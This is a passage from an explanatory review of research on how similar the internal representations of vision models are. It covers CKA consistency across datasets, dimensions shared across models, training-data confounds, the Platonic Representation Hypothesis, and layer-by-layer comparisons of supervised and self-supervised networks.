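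Suppose three models have CKA scores of 0.8 (A and B), 0.5 (A and C) and 0.4 (B and C) on everyday photographs, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on flowers. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 because every score fell by 0.3, even though the models are much less alike on flowers. Ciernik and colleagues call this correlation "consistency". It shows whether the ranking of model pairs holds across datasets, not how similar the models are.

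The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of collections. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models and least consistent between supervised and image-text models. Architecture made little difference to consistency, although similarities between a transformer and a convolutional network were slightly less consistent than those within either type. Image-text models had the highest CKA scores with one another, whatever their architecture.

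Ciernik and colleagues also made t-SNE plots in which each dot was a model. In all three collections they plotted, the image-text models and most self-supervised models formed separate clusters, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. t-SNE plots are weak evidence of how distinct groups are, but the consistency scores support the same conclusion.

The larger problem is the training data. This table counts the models by objective and by the images they learned from.

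| Objective | ImageNet (1,000 or about 21,000 classes) | Larger image collections |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 30 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 4 |
| Captions | 0 | 14 |

Every comparison between a supervised model and an image-text model therefore also compares ImageNet with a much larger collection. These comparisons have the lowest consistency, and the data could explain that just as well as the objective. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap.

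As a check, they chose six models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each kind of objective, and compared each with the three groups. For all six, similarities to the self-supervised group were the most consistent. Even the supervised ResNet-50 had more consistent similarities to self-supervised models than to other supervised ones. This makes architecture an unlikely explanation, but the six models also differ in training data. Only the supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50s were trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

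The choice of layer may also matter. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that the features they took from self-supervised models may be further from the training task than those they took from the other models. If so, some of the apparent effect of the objective could come from the layer's distance from the loss, which had a large effect in the experiments on single networks.

### Dimensions that recur across models

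Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found no single factor that explained what 162 models had in common. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the penultimate features from each model. From these they computed a table S of the similarities between images, then looked for a table W of non-negative numbers, with 50 columns, such that

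S_ij ≈ Σ_k W_ik W_jk.

Each column k is a dimension that gives every image a score. One dimension might have high scores for animals and another for red objects. Two images are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

The researchers matched the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its 161 matches, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically had an agreement of about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions varied a good deal between models. People who looked at the top images for each dimension judged that 80% of the highly universal dimensions grouped images at least partly by meaning. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions.

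Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the bottom of the scale. The shared dimensions therefore depend on training and do not come from architecture alone.

Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores for each model and, to separate the possible causes, compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² is an estimate of how much of the variation between models the grouping explains.

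| What varied | Models | What stayed the same | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | ImageNet classification | Not significant, ω² = 0.07 |
| Task, from removing noise to naming objects | 23 | ResNet-50, training images | Significant, ω² = 0.60 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Higher for contrastive, not significant |
| Views, captions or both | 9 | Vision transformers, training images | Not significant, ω² = 0.38 |
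| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 classes | 12 | Architecture family | None detected |
| Web collection | 7 | Large CLIP transformer | Models varied less than random sets of seven |

(Contrastive objectives bring views of the same image together and push different images apart.)

Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither architecture, objective nor training data accounts for universality. But a comparison of nine or ten models can easily miss a real effect, and the estimate of 0.38 for views and captions is larger than the 0.07 for architecture. The clearest effect in the table came from changing the task while keeping the architecture and images the same. Naming objects or scenes gave the most universal dimensions, and tasks based on simple two-dimensional properties gave the least. However, all 23 of these networks scored low, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median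 of 0.22 for the full set. The task therefore explains differences among unusual networks better than why most models share dimensions.

Average universality can also hide an effect of architecture. If 80 convolutional networks shared one set of dimensions and 80 transformers shared a completely different set, each model would match 79 others and fail to match 80, so every model would score about 0.5. The two architectures would have the same average score even though architecture determined every dimension. The real set had 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, so a complete split would have given the convolutional networks higher scores, but a partial split might not have shown up.

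The two surveys are therefore compatible. Models with different objectives could have equally universal dimensions but differ in how consistently their similarities to other models hold across datasets.

### Training data as a rival explanation

According to Ciernik and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that training data strongly influences how similar models are to each other, potentially more than architecture or objective does. Mahner and colleagues, who reused most of the models from that work, cite it instead on how well models match brains and behaviour. A factor can affect one of these outcomes and not the other.

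To test the effect of training data, Ciernik and colleagues compared ImageNet-trained versions of four convolutional architectures with versions trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. All eight models learned from labels. The models trained on scenes had more consistent similarities than those trained on ImageNet. In another small comparison, Mahner and colleagues found that a model trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, while similar models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

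By contrast, increasing the number of ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 21,000 had no detectable effect, and CLIP models trained on different web collections had similar scores. The content of the images may therefore matter more than their number, though both tests of content used very few models.

An apparent effect of architecture can also come from the age of the designs. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that vision transformers and convolutional networks differed in how well they matched human behaviour, but the difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at recent architectures. Many older convolutional networks benefit less from very large datasets. The researchers also call their results on training method inconclusive, because method and dataset size were strongly correlated.

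### Do capable models become alike anyway?

Huh and colleagues (2024) found that models' representations tend to become more similar as the models become more capable, even between vision and language models. They suggested that models are approaching a shared statistical description of the world, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, architecture and objective will both matter less as models improve.

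When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, this trend weakened for CKA but not for shared neighbours, though Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have caused much of the drop. Gröger and colleagues also found that the distances between neighbours did not converge in the same way. They therefore proposed the narrower claim that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

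*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection, which is that CKA and neighbour counts differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of images and depends on how similar each pair is, while a neighbour count covers only nearby pairs and ignores their exact distances. To separate these differences, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all n images with the smallest total length. Each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that two models have in common.

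Suppose one model places four images along a line at A = 0, B = 1, C = 3 and D = 7. Its tree links A to B, B to C and C to D. A second model that places them at 0, 1, 2 and 10 has the same three links, so the score is 1 despite the different distances. A third model that places them in the order C, A, B, D shares only the link between A and B with the first, so the score is 1/3.

After the same correction for chance, this score generally rose with model capability, as the neighbour count did. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, both trends weakened. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole dataset.

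The tree reflects less of the large-scale structure than this suggests. If no distances are tied, it always links each image to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Matching nearest neighbours could therefore raise the score even if the models' large-scale arrangements differed.

The test of distances is also very strict at some settings. You and colleagues first rescale the distances, then give each shared link a weight of

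exp(−|ln d_1 − ln d_2| / τ),

where d_1 and d_2 are its lengths in the two models. If the lengths differ by 1%, the weight is 0.99 at τ = 1, 0.37 at τ = 0.01 and practically zero at τ = 0.0001. Two models could fail the strictest test and still produce almost identical plots.

The surveys of vision models give the general claim only limited support. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between universality and ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or model size (0.08). Ciernik and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity depends on the images. On single-subject datasets, such as flowers or pets, pairs of models with similar accuracy tended to have high CKA. On ImageNet, many pairs had high accuracy but low CKA. They suggest that models can successfully classify varied photographs with informative backgrounds in more than one way.

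Even if models' features clearly become more alike as capability increases, design may still matter, because models trained with the same objective could remain the most similar to one another.

### Below the final layers

Most of these comparisons use features at or near the end of the network, where changing the loss had the largest effect in ResNet-50. They may therefore overstate how much the objective matters in intermediate layers.

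Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, tested this layer by layer. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, either with labels or with SimCLR, a contrastive objective, using three seeds for each. SimCLR makes two views of every image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. For view i, whose partner is view j, the loss is

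−ln [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ)],

where s is the cosine between two output vectors and τ is a temperature.

In SimCLR, photographs of two different cats give four views, two of each cat. With τ = 0.5, suppose one view has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with both views of the other cat. Its loss is 0.34. If its similarity with one view of the other cat rises to 0.9, the loss rises to 0.79. SimCLR's loss therefore doesn't directly reward grouping cats together, and it penalises similar features for different cats.

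Despite this, the supervised and SimCLR networks had similar features through most of their depth, as measured by CKA, and diverged rapidly only in the last group of residual blocks. In both networks, linear probes became more accurate with depth, and the features increasingly matched the arrangement of the class labels. Near the end, this match increased much faster in the supervised network, while SimCLR's features became much less sensitive to cropping and colour changes.

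How similar the features in intermediate layers are depends on whether they are measured before or after a residual block adds its update to its input. The two objectives produced similar features after the addition, but the updates themselves were much less alike beyond the earliest layers. An analyst could therefore conclude from plots of the updates that the objective matters throughout the network, or from plots of the sums that it matters only near the end.

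The runs also differed in length (1,300 epochs for SimCLR and 300 with labels), batch size and how the images were altered. These differences could account for some of the divergence in the late layers, but they make the similarity of the intermediate layers more striking. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) found that the two kinds of network also behave alike, with both relying heavily on texture and making similar errors. This is only indirect evidence about hidden layers, because networks with different intermediate features can behave the same way.

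In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared both architectures and objectives, using layers from throughout each network. One set of networks had 19 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, all trained to classify ImageNet. The other had nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, recognising how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. They split each layer's features into principal components and tested how well a weighted combination of another network's activations could predict each component.

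The results were similar for both sets. Most components were specific to one network, but a small number appeared in nearly all of them, at every depth. So neither a shared architecture nor a shared task is necessary for some intermediate features to recur. The test can't show that they recur at the same depth, because Chen and Bonner predicted each component from all the layers of the other network at once. This avoids having to pair transformer layers with ResNet layers, which don't correspond one to one, but it means that a component from the middle of one network could match features near the end of another.

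Chen and Bonner also found components shared by all 20 of the untrained ResNet-18s they tested, each with different random weights. Mahner and colleagues reported near-zero scores, perhaps because they looked for a single matching dimension in the penultimate layer, which is a much stricter test than Chen and Bonner's weighted combination of all layers. The components shared by untrained networks were less like activity in the human visual cortex than those shared by trained ones, so training seems to change which features recur.

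When Chen and Bonner trained the 20 ResNet-18s on the same task and images, most components were specific to one network. A feature that appears in one model but not another is therefore weak evidence that the models' architectures or objectives caused the difference.
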